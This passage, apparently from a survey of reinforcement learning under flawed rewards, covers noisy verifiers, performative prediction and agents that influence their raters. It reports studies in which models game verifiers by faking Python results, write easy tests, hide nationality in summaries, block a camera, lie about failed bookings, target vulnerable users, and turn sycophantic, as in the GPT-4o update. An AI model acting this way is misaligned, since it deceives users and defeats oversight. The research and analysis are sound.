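
Majority voting also requires the true reward to be the most common observed value. If 70% of binary rewards are flipped, the majority is wrong, and voting can't detect the error. The good CartPole scores achieved with estimated flip rates at this noise level are therefore hard to explain by voting alone.

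Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2024), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, replaced the vote with a neural network, which can pool evidence from similar states. The network predicts the distribution of observed rewards for each state, action and next state, and the method treats the most likely range as the true one. In simulated robot tasks, this method scored best or within 5% of the best in 44 of 48 settings. Wang and colleagues' correction did worse than plain PPO in two of the four tasks, even when given the exact flip rates. Chen and colleagues suggest this was because it ignores similarities between states and uses a scaling factor that is hard to set. Their method still assumes that errors depend only on the true reward.

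### Why the two results are compatible

World 2 in the robot example, where the sensor reverses every reward, also fits Wang and colleagues' model. Both error rates are 100%, so J is −1, and the formula turns an observed 1 into 0 and an observed 0 into 1. A robot that knew these rates could recover every true reward. But it can't learn them from its observations, which are the same as in world 1, where both rates are zero. So correcting even random error requires outside information. Either the error rates or an assurance that most observations are correct is enough to correct the rewards in every state.

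Correcting systematic error requires information about particular states or behaviours. In the shower, the sensor reports 1 whatever the true reward is, so FPR is 100%, FNR is 0% and J is 0. The formula would divide by zero, and a majority vote would return 1 as the shower's true reward.

An average error rate hides this problem. Suppose the robot visits every room equally often, and of the ten rooms with a true reward of 0, only the shower has an observed reward of 1. The overall FPR is 10% and the FNR is zero. The correction leaves an observed 1 at 1 and changes an observed 0 to −0.11, so the shower still looks as good as the best room. Once the robot spends all its time there, the FPR for the rewards it receives is 100%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) draws the same distinction for language models, which can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors but not random ones. An adversary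 who chooses when to alter the reward can also violate the assumption of fixed error rates while keeping the average rate low.

### Errors that depend on the answer

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this boundary in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training language models on arithmetic problems. They added controlled errors to an exact verifier, so they could track the true reward throughout. Without these errors, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. Moderate random errors slowed training but hardly affected the final accuracy.

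Systematic false negatives mostly caused delays too, because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while an OLMo model added repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

Systematic false positives did more damage. When the verifier also accepted answers close to the right one, its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, and the model's accuracy stopped improving. When it accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy also levelled off too low. When it accepted any answer containing "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, because the model learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up result.

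The initial false positive rate didn't predict the models' final accuracy. It was lower when the researchers accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer than when they accepted them on both sides, but the models ended up less accurate. A correction based on the initial error rates would not have solved this, because once every answer earns a reward of 1, the corrected rewards are all the same too.

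Egashira and colleagues then used the exact verifier for some training steps. Using it for one step in ten restored most of the lost accuracy where training had levelled off, but preventing the collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the model kept triggering the error but learned to combine the trigger with correct arithmetic. These results come from one kind of task with hand-made errors, and developers often use an imperfect verifier because an exact one is too expensive or doesn't exist.

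## Policies that change the environment they are trained in

Even rewards measured without error can mislead an agent in a performative environment, where the environment's behavior depends on the deployed policy. For example, a navigation app learns travel times from traffic that depends partly on the advice it gave last week. A designer could try to predict the environment's response, or at least look for a policy that remains a good choice after the environment has responded.

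### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formalised the problem for models that only make predictions. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) gives the example of a bank that uses the number of open credit lines to predict whether a customer will default. Customers may then open more credit lines to improve their chances of a loan, and the bank's old data would no longer describe its applicants.

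The common response is repeated retraining, in which the developer deploys a model, collects new data, fits the next model to that data and starts again. Suppose a traffic app predicts the delay on a main road, and drivers avoid the road when the prediction is high, so that in minutes

actual delay = 30 − 0.5 × predicted delay

If the app predicts 30, the delay is 15. If it then predicts 15, the delay is 22.5, and further retraining brings the prediction closer to 20. A prediction of 20 produces a delay of 20, so retraining no longer changes the prediction. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it produces.

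If drivers respond twice as strongly, the delay is 30 minus the prediction. Retraining then alternates between predictions of 30 and 0 forever, although 15 would be stable. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if ρ = Lβ/α is below 1. L measures how far the data shifts when the model changes, β measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and α measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. For squared error, β and α are equal, so ρ equals L, which is 0.5 for the first group of drivers and 1 for the second.

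The traffic app has only one number to set, so it is easy to solve for 15 directly. With many parameters, this may be impractical. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once ρ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known efficient algorithm. This holds even when the loss is quadratic and the data shifts linearly with the model.

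Some problems can be easier than this worst case. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that retraining can overcome strong performative effects if the data contains even a small stable signal and the developer normalises or regularises the model suitably. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) considers data that shifts partly because of the model and partly for outside reasons. Retraining on the latest such data works well when the shifts are mild, but not when they are unpredictable.

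### Stable and optimal policies

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea from predictions to policies. When the agent deploys a policy π, the environment becomes a Markov decision process M(π), with its own transition rule and reward rule. Let V(π′, M(π)) be the expected return of policy π′ in the environment that π produces. There are then two ways for π to be best:

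- π is performatively stable if V(π, M(π)) ≥ V(π′, M(π)) for every policy π′.
- π is performatively optimal if V(π, M(π)) ≥ V(π′, M(π′)) for every policy π′.

The definition of stability compares policies in a fixed environment, while the definition of optimality lets the environment respond to each policy. Anagnostides and colleagues relate stability to a Nash equilibrium, in which each side does its best given what the other is doing now, and optimality to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one side commits first and anticipates the other's response.

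Mandal and colleagues show with a one-state example that the two can differ. The agent picks action a with probability θ and action b otherwise. Action a gives a reward of ½ − εθ and action b gives ½ + εθ, for some small positive ε. For example, a radio station might play unfamiliar songs (a) and hits (b). Listeners enjoy the hits more when the station plays more unfamiliar songs between them, but they enjoy each unfamiliar song less as the number of unfamiliar songs grows.

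Whenever θ is above 0, b pays more, so a station that retrains on its current ratings will play only hits. At θ = 0 both actions pay ½ and the station has no reason to change. This is the only stable policy. The average reward for any θ is

θ(½ − εθ) + (1 − θ)(½ + εθ) = ½ + εθ(1 − 2θ)

which is highest at θ = ¼, where it equals ½ + ε/8. If ε = 0.2, the optimal policy earns 0.525 per song and the stable one 0.5. At the optimal policy, hits pay 0.55 and unfamiliar songs 0.45, so the ratings seem to show that the station should drop the unfamiliar songs. If it does, the extra enjoyment of the hits disappears as well.

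The ratings in this example are exact, but they only show how each song is rated under the current mix. More of them would not help, because the station needs to know how each song would be rated under a different mix.

### Why regularisation makes retraining converge

Mandal and colleagues describe a policy by its discounted visit counts d(s, a), one for each state and action. In each round, the agent observes the current reward r(s, a) and chooses the visit counts that maximise

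Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) − (λ/2) Σ d(s, a)²

The second term is a regulariser. It penalises policies that concentrate on a few states and actions, and λ sets its strength.

For the radio station with ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, maximising this expression gives a simple rule for the next share of unfamiliar songs:

θ′ = ½ − (0.02/λ) θ, or 0 if that is negative

At λ = 0.01 the rule is θ′ = ½ − 2θ, and a station that starts at 0 alternates between 0 and ½ forever. At λ = 0.04 the rule is θ′ = ½ − θ/2, and the share goes from 0 to ½, ¼ and ⅜, eventually settling at ⅓. A strong enough penalty makes each change of policy smaller than the last, whereas without one a tiny difference in reward can make the agent switch completely from one action to another.

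The penalty also changes the policy that retraining converges to. Playing unfamiliar songs a third of the time happens to earn 0.522, more than the unregularised stable policy. But as λ grows, the share of unfamiliar songs approaches ½, where the reward is 0.5 again. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that adding regularisation to force convergence can remove the meaningful equilibria.

With more than one state, the set of possible visit counts also changes when the rules change. The machine from the first section stays in good condition if the operator always runs it gently. At γ = 0.9, this policy makes 10 discounted visits to the good state and none to the worn one. If the rules change so that gentle running wears the machine out one time in five, the same policy makes about 8.5 visits to the good state and 1.5 to the worn one. No policy that runs the machine this way can still achieve the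 old counts.

Proofs for performative prediction do not apply here because they assume that the set of available models stays fixed. Mandal and colleagues instead analyse the dual problem, whose solutions assign a number to each state and come from a fixed set. They show that each round of retraining brings the dual solution closer to a fixed point and then translate this result back into visit counts.

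### How much regularisation the guarantee needs

The proof needs the environment to respond smoothly. If two policies' visit counts differ by some distance, their reward rules may differ by at most L_r times that distance and their transition rules by at most L_p times it. This sensitivity assumption excludes thresholds, such as a price at which all customers leave at once. For S states, retraining then converges if

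λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2L_r + 5S L_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

Suppose there are 10 states with four actions each, γ is 0.9, and both sensitivities are only 0.01. The formula then requires λ to be about 2 million. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can have a return above 10, but the penalty is at least 2.5 million even for a policy that spreads its visits evenly. With this λ, the rewards can move the visit counts a distance of at most about 0.000003 from those the agent would choose if every reward were zero. At γ = 0.5, λ would still have to exceed 3,000.

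At twice the required λ, 31 rounds of retraining bring the visit counts within 0.01 of the stable ones. Convergence is this fast because the agent almost entirely ignores the reward. Mandal and colleagues also bound how far the regularised solution can be from a stable policy for the original rewards. Leaving out constants, that bound is about 3.5 million in the same example, so it gives no information about a return that cannot exceed 10. The bound falls below 10 only if the sensitivities are below about 0.00000003. Mandal and colleagues expect that a more careful analysis would improve these results.

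Their experiments converged with far less regularisation. In a grid world, one agent steers a shared character towards a goal, and other agents can overrule its moves at a cost. An ordinary cell costs 0.01, a dangerous one 0.5 and an intervention 0.05. Each of the other agents has a slightly wrong map and responds to the first agent's policy, so to the first agent they are part of the environment. The parameter β controls how sharply they respond.

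At λ = 1, retraining failed to converge when the response was very sharp (β = 200). At β = 10, it converged only with enough regularisation, and more regularisation made it converge faster. Taking one gradient step per round also converged if the step was small, but diverged if it was large. When the agent had to estimate the environment from samples, it ended near the stable policy, and closer with more samples. The agent sees only the states its current policy visits, so the theory for this case also assumes that those visits cover what the next policy would do.

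These experiments measured whether the policy stopped changing and how well it did in the environment it had produced. They did not compare it with the performatively optimal policy, so they don't show how much reward the agent loses by converging to a stable policy instead.

### Environments that adjust gradually

Mandal and colleagues assume that the environment responds fully as soon as the agent deploys a policy, but people usually take longer to respond. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models a gradual response, in which each round's environment depends on both the new policy and the previous environment. If the agent keeps deploying the same policy, the environment approaches a limit, and the policy is stable if it is the best one for that limiting environment.

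Rank and colleagues compare three ways to retrain an agent. The first retrains after every round. The second deploys the same policy for several rounds and retrains once the environment has adjusted. The third, their own method, is mixed delayed repeated retraining, which also waits but retrains on combined data from several of those rounds.

In their theory, waiting needs fewer retrainings, and it needs less regularisation when the environment depends only weakly on the policy. Combining data helps most when the environment changes slowly, because earlier rounds resemble the latest one. Suppose the agent deploys each policy for five rounds. By their formula, the combined method can need as little as 30% of the samples per round if the environment carries over strongly from one round to the next (a coefficient of 0.8), but about 70% if it carries over weakly (0.3). In their simulations, the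 combined method converged faster and found better solutions than the other two.

Waiting does not always help when the conditions of these theorems don't hold. Suppose the drivers who made the traffic app alternate between 30 and 0 move only halfway towards their new behaviour each day. If the app retrains daily, and both the delay and the prediction start at 30, the next delay is ½ × 30 + ½ × 0 = 15, the stable value. If the app waits until drivers have fully adjusted, it alternates between 30 and 0 again.

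All these methods keep a separate entry for each state and action. In 2024 Mandal and Radanovic extended retraining to linear decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features. This allows for many more states. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025), that method also converges to a stable policy under a similar condition on regularisation. So does a 2025 method by Vasilis Pollatos and colleagues for partly corrupted data.

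### Measuring the environment's response

Reaching the optimal policy requires information about how the environment would respond to other policies. For predictive models, Izzo and colleagues introduced the first method proven to converge to the performative optimum. Each gradient step accounts for the model's effect on the data. For reinforcement learning, Chen and Huang gave the first polynomial-time method for reaching the performative optimum, the zeroth-order Frank-Wolfe algorithm.

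"Zeroth-order" means that the algorithm uses only measured returns and needs no formula for their gradient. It changes the policy slightly in a random direction, deploys it, and measures the return after the environment has responded. It then repeats this in the opposite direction. The difference between the two returns, divided by the distance between the two policies, estimates the slope of the return in that direction.

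Suppose the radio station plays unfamiliar songs 10% of the time. It tries 11%, which earns 0.51716 per song, and 9%, which earns 0.51476. The slope is 0.0024/0.02 = 0.12, so the station should play more unfamiliar songs. Retraining would lead it to play fewer, because retraining uses only the current ratings, in which an unfamiliar song earns 0.04 less than a hit. At 25% the measured slope is zero and the station has reached the optimum.

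The algorithm averages over many random directions. In each state, it then shifts some probability towards the action with the highest estimated slope (the Frank-Wolfe step). It keeps every action's probability above a small minimum because the entropy bonus in its objective makes the gradient grow without limit as a probability approaches zero.

Noise increases the number of songs needed for these comparisons. If each song's rating has a standard deviation of 0.5, the station would need about 347,000 songs under each policy before the difference of 0.0024 was twice its standard error. Comparing 0% with 20% would take about 3,500 songs under each policy. The wider comparison gives the same slope in this example, but it is generally less accurate because the slope changes between the two policies.

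Chen and Huang's guarantee has three conditions:

- The reward and transition rules change smoothly with the policy.
- Every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency.
- The entropy bonus is strong enough to outweigh the environment's response.

Under these conditions, a policy is optimal if no small change would improve it. The number of policy evaluations needed to reach an error of e grows roughly as 1/e⁴, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many. The optimal policy maximizes the objective with the entropy bonus, so it may not be the policy with the highest reward.

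Their experiment used a simulated environment with five states, four actions and γ = 0.95, in which the reward for an action equals the deployed policy's probability of taking it. Both methods started from the uniform policy. Retraining stayed there, because every action earns 0.25 under that policy and the entropy bonus favours keeping it. The new method reached a much better policy, which was possible because an agent that always takes the same action in a given state earns 1 per step.

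This is limited evidence for the method. The comparison used one environment and a starting point that retraining could not leave. The guarantee also did not cover the experiment, because the third condition would require an entropy weight of at least 20,000 and the experiment used 0.5. The starting policy shows that the guarantee fails here. By symmetry, its measured slope is zero in every direction, yet its value is only 0.94 per step including the entropy bonus, compared with 1 for always taking the same action.

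The algorithm evaluated about 802,000 policies, using 1,000 random directions in each of 401 iterations. The experimenters could compute each policy's value from the known rules, but on a real service, each evaluation would require deploying a policy to users and waiting for them to respond.

### Randomising over policies

Sometimes no single stable policy exists. Suppose a traffic app predicts the delay on a main road. If it predicts 15 minutes or more, all drivers avoid the road and there is no delay. If it predicts less, they take the road and cause a delay of 30 minutes. Retraining on the observed delay therefore always changes the prediction.

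Farina and Perdomo (2026) showed in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that there is always a stable mixture of models, even when the data responds abruptly. A mixture is stable if no single model would have done better on the data that all its members produced. For example, the app could predict 15 minutes on half of all days and just under 15 on the rest, which would make delays of 0 and 30 minutes equally common. The best fixed prediction for this data is 15 minutes, which is no more accurate than the mixture. Retraining would therefore not help, even though each prediction is wrong by about 15 minutes.

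Finding such a mixture can take many deployments, which often cost more than collecting data. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) reduces the number of deployments exponentially, again without assuming that the data changes smoothly with the policy.

In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), Mandal showed that this result does not fully extend to reinforcement learning, because actions in successive states depend on each other. For example, an agent might have to pass ten checkpoints, choosing left or right at each, and earn a reward only if it passes them all. In one version of the environment, left is always safe and right is safe 80% of the time. In the other version, the two are reversed. The environment responds to each deployed policy by becoming whichever version is worse for that policy.

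Each deployed policy can then pass all ten checkpoints at most 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the time. If the environments are held fixed, an agent that always goes left succeeds every time in the first environment and 11% of the time in the second. An agent that always goes right has the opposite results. Whatever mixture of environments the deployed policies produced, at least one of these two agents succeeds at least 55% of the time on average. No mixture of policies is stable, because one of these agents always does clearly better in the environments that the mixture produces.

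Mandal calls this standard "global stability" and proposes a weaker one, "local stability", which considers only small changes to the deployed policies. In the example, if both environments occur equally often, left and right each succeed 90% of the time at any one checkpoint, so changing the choice gains nothing unless the policy makes the same choice at all ten. Mandal proves that a simple algorithm can always approach local stability, however abruptly the environment responds. After each deployment, the algorithm raises the probability of actions with high estimated value, giving more weight to states that the policy visits often.

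For global stability, Mandal assumes that under any policy, the transition probabilities for each state and action differ from a fixed reference by at most R in total. A similar algorithm then gets within γR/(1 − γ)³ of global stability. At γ = 0.9 and R = 0.01, this gap is 9, while the return cannot exceed 10. Mandal also proves a lower bound on the gap for any algorithm given a restricted number of runs, which is only 0.011 in this example. The smallest achievable gap could therefore lie anywhere between 0.011 and 9.

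The method draws one policy at random for each run, and its theory covers only environments that respond to the policy drawn. Drivers who know only an app's average behavior would respond to the whole mixture instead.

### What happens when the reward is a proxy

Mandal's 2026 paper is purely theoretical, and the experiments in the other reinforcement learning papers all used small simulated environments. None shows how a method performs on a service with real users. The simulations also gave the agent the reward it was meant to maximise, so they do not test what happens when the agent receives a proxy instead.

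In one version of the news app from the first section, showing article B raised its click rate from 20% towards 80%, while the better article A stayed at 30%. Suppose B's click rate now rises linearly with the share of visitors who see it. "Always A" and "always B" are then both stable. Retraining leads to "always B" if the app starts by showing B to more than one visitor in six, and to "always A" if it starts with fewer. "Always B" is the performative optimum in clicks.

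An app that starts with A and retrains will therefore keep showing A, the better article, while a method that finds the performative optimum will switch to B. In this example, better optimisation makes the outcome worse. Whether an app should try to change its readers' habits at all is a separate question.

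## Agents that influence the people who reward them

An agent's environment may include the people whose clicks or ratings supply its reward. In the last version of the news app, showing article B made more readers click on it, so a better optimiser showed more of B. An agent that collects ratings over many steps can likewise gain by changing its raters, because a person who becomes easier to please gives higher ratings from then on. Nobody has to program this aim, because people's reactions are part of the environment's transition rule and long-horizon training favours any action that leads to more reward later.

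### When changing the rater pays

Carroll and colleagues model this problem as a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has a family of reward rules R_θ(s, a), rather than the single rule of an ordinary Markov decision process. Here θ is the person's cognitive state, the preferences, beliefs and moods that affect how they evaluate an action. The transition rule P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability of the next situation and cognitive state together, so the agent's actions can change which reward rule applies.

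In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob's scores for the two actions depend on his state:

| Bob's state | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the agent maximises real-time reward, which scores each step by Bob's state at that step. Doing nothing earns 10H over H steps. Showing conspiracy theories every time earns −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, for a total of 100H − 200. Doing nothing earns more over two steps (20 against 0), but influence earns more over three (100 against 30), and the gap grows with each further step. With discounted rewards over an infinite horizon, influence earns more when the discount factor γ is above 0.55.

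Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible reward rules and a change the agent cannot reverse. If the best average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, influencing the person is optimal over a long enough horizon. Any reward lost at first affects only how long that horizon must be.

A defender of real-time reward could argue that the agent has done well by Bob because he really is more satisfied afterwards. This argument assumes that a score of 100 from one version of Bob can compensate for −100 from another. Philosophers disagree about whether scores from a person's different selves can be compared, and whether adding them up measures how well that person's life is going.

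### Short-sighted learners that still exploit their influence

An agent that considers only the next reward would leave Bob in his natural state. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that it can be hard in practice to make a learner this short-sighted. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learner's behaviour causes in its own data. For example, a recommender that predicts clicks can improve its accuracy by predicting better or by driving away users who are hard to predict.

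Krueger and colleagues built two small tests in which a learner could gain by changing its own future data. In the first, it predicts two random numbers, each with a mean of 0, so the best prediction for both is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly 0 in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting 0 for both gives an average total squared error of 2 per round. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the second number every round adds about 0.25 to that number's error but removes the first number's error, so the total falls to about 1.25.

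The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next one by 1. An agent that always defects earns −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. With γ = 0, the agent should ignore the next round and defect.

Ordinary gradient-based learners almost always behaved as intended in both tests. The researchers then added an outer training loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With this loop, the learners often sacrificed current performance to improve their future data, although the loss and reward functions had not changed. Each learner was still short-sighted, but the outer loop favoured those that had already benefited from their earlier choices. Larger populations and more frequent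 replacement made this behaviour more common.

The outer loop had this effect even when it replaced learners after every round. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so its current reward tends to be higher. A similar error can occur in Q-learning without an outer loop, because the estimate for an action also reflects the moves that usually came before it. With γ = 0, Q-learning cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

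Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices affected readers' interests and how often they returned. With population-based training, the recommender's predictions became accurate sooner, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. The simulation guaranteed some change, and population-based training increased it only among learners with an accuracy above 60%, which suggests that less accurate ones could not exploit their influence on readers.

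One proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner gets the benefit of its influence. This largely worked in two small tests but not in a recommender simulation. A company that compares versions of a product after a month of use and keeps the one with the most engagement is also running an outer loop. The experiments did not cover this case, but the comparison can favour a version that has changed its users, even if each version was trained only to get the next click.

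A short horizon can also encourage influence. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, clickbait gets more engagement now but makes users distrust later recommendations. A system with a one-step horizon keeps choosing clickbait, while one with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Shortening the horizon removes influence that takes time to increase reward, but it can keep the system from accounting for the later losses caused by influence that increases reward immediately.

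### Whose evaluation counts

A designer could instead keep the long horizon and score every step by Bob's initial preferences. If Bob starts in his natural state, the agent does nothing. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the designer records his preferences, the agent keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If he later loses interest by chance, the agent draws him back in, because his initial self would have wanted that.

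Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Measuring a person's preferences again may not end it, because someone the agent has kept in one state will report the preferences that go with that state.

Following a person's initial preferences can also lead an agent to change that person. For example, Derek wants to be a poet but would dislike the life if he became one. An agent that follows his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he then gives each step a score of −10.

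Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives. The table shows what each recommends if Bob starts in his natural state and Derek starts out wanting to be a poet:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Influence | Do nothing |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Influence | Influence |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Do nothing | Influence |
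| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the AI | Do nothing | Influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | Do nothing | Influence |
| Privileged reward | A version of the person that the designer chooses | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
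| ParetoUD | Every version, none of which may end up worse off than without the AI | Do nothing | Do nothing |

The objectives fail for related reasons. If one version of a person can overrule the others, the agent may influence the person in ways that those versions reject. Constrained real-time reward avoids this by forbidding any change in how the person develops, and ParetoUD avoids it by giving every version a veto. Both can leave the agent able to do little. A better objective may exist, but the eight compared here include the most obvious candidates.

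Even with preferences in the state, somebody has to decide whose evaluation counts before the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, as explained in the first section. When the agent first shows Bob conspiracy theories, the enlarged state contains his natural self before the step and the conspiracy theorist after it. The natural self scores the action −100 and the conspiracy theorist scores it 100, so the reward rule has to use one of these scores or combine them. The simplest choice is to use the score from before the step, which is the same as real-time reward.

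Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She scores a nudge at −100 while tired, but at 100 once she has energy. All the numbers match Bob's, so an objective that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases the same way, even though many people would approve of nudging Diana but not of converting Bob.

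### Language models trained on users' ratings

Carroll and colleagues liken the standard way of training language models on human feedback to the final-reward objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Users often reveal much more about themselves to the model than paid annotators do, so a model trained on users' ratings can learn to treat different users differently.

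Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that its developers had already trained to avoid harmful answers. In each round it talked to simulated users, a second language model gave the conversations a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the model on the results. The experiments used 128,000 opening prompts in four settings:

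- In therapy-style chats, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use or violence. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking chats, the booking tool failed but the user could not see this. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- In advice chats, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The model learned to leave out the risks and make them more likely to try it.
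- In political chats, the model learned to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, and similar ones appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. At this stage, all the simulated users rewarded the harmful answers, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

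Such targeting is hard to detect with general tests. Training on user feedback often did not change scores on standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores were the same as before training.

Adding safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but made the model look safer in these tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more in some settings. In the booking chats, however, the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to discourage users from booking instead.

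The simulated users are the main weakness of this evidence. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, and the experiments don't show how many real users would reward such answers. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. That study supports the basic mechanism with real people, but in less harmful situations.

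### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

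The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought that the model's memory of past conversations could make sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated these causes, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

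Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good and a small group of trial users seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the positive results from users. The trial was a poor check on a reward based on ratings because it relied partly on the same kind of approval. If users like flattery, both the training and the trial favour a model that flatters.

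In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over behavioural problems even when user trials look good. The episode shows that a model can become more sycophantic after developers add user ratings to its reward, but not that the model targeted vulnerable users or planned to change anyone's preferences.

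### Approval in place of future reward

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) is a way to shorten the horizon without losing all foresight. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train the agent to maximise

immediate reward + overseer's approval

for each action, with no credit for what happens later. The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help in the future. The agent can therefore learn a long plan if the overseer sees the value of each step, but it gets no extra reward for setting up a later exploit that the overseer has not understood.

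Suppose a recommender earns 10 for clickbait and 6 for a good article, and an overseer subtracts 8 from the clickbait's reward for the damage they expect it to do to readers' trust. Clickbait then scores 2, less than the good article's 6. If the overseer doesn't foresee the damage, clickbait scores higher, at 10.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests that made poor code look good. With MONA, it earned less observed reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

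In the second environment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the summary alone. By design, the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality every time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it described the English applicant's finances more negatively than the Welsh applicant's. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

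The third was a grid world in which an agent could earn a second reward by blocking a camera. Agents with long horizons learned to block it, while the MONA agent did not. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. With a suitable horizon, it still avoided the exploit, but a designer would have to find that horizon.

Approval has to come from a judgement about the plan, not from its actual outcome. In the loan task, the researchers also based approval on the result when a fixed copy of the model made the decision. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary, because doing so improved that result. This is a problem for systems that rely on user ratings, because a user who has already followed the advice is judging its outcome and may have changed as a result.

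MONA also limits performance, because an agent can't learn an excellent strategy whose early steps look pointless to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts until after the game. They do not recommend MONA for current systems and would improve monitoring first.

MONA also does not prevent exploits that take only one step, such as a flattering answer that gets a thumbs-up. In the therapy and political settings that Williams and colleagues studied, each conversation had a single reply, so the horizon could not be shortened. When they tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. The evidence that long horizons make influence worse therefore comes mainly from theory and small simulations, while the failures seen in chatbots have mostly involved short exchanges.

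### Influence that people want

A ban on influence would rule out much of what people want from AI systems. A tutor is supposed to change what a student believes and can do, and a person may use a therapy chatbot to think differently. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision alarm, which changes its own data by helping drivers avoid crashes. They also distinguish removing an agent's incentive to change people's preferences from giving it an incentive to keep those preferences fixed. The second would discourage the agent from giving someone good evidence that might change their mind.

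ParetoUD allows some influence of this kind. Suppose a student values a course of lessons at 2 beforehand and at 5 afterwards, and values having no lessons at 0 both times. The student prefers the lessons both before and after, so a tutor may give them. The rule would not allow the trainer to nudge Diana, because she objects when she is tired, even though she would be glad of the nudge once she was exercising.

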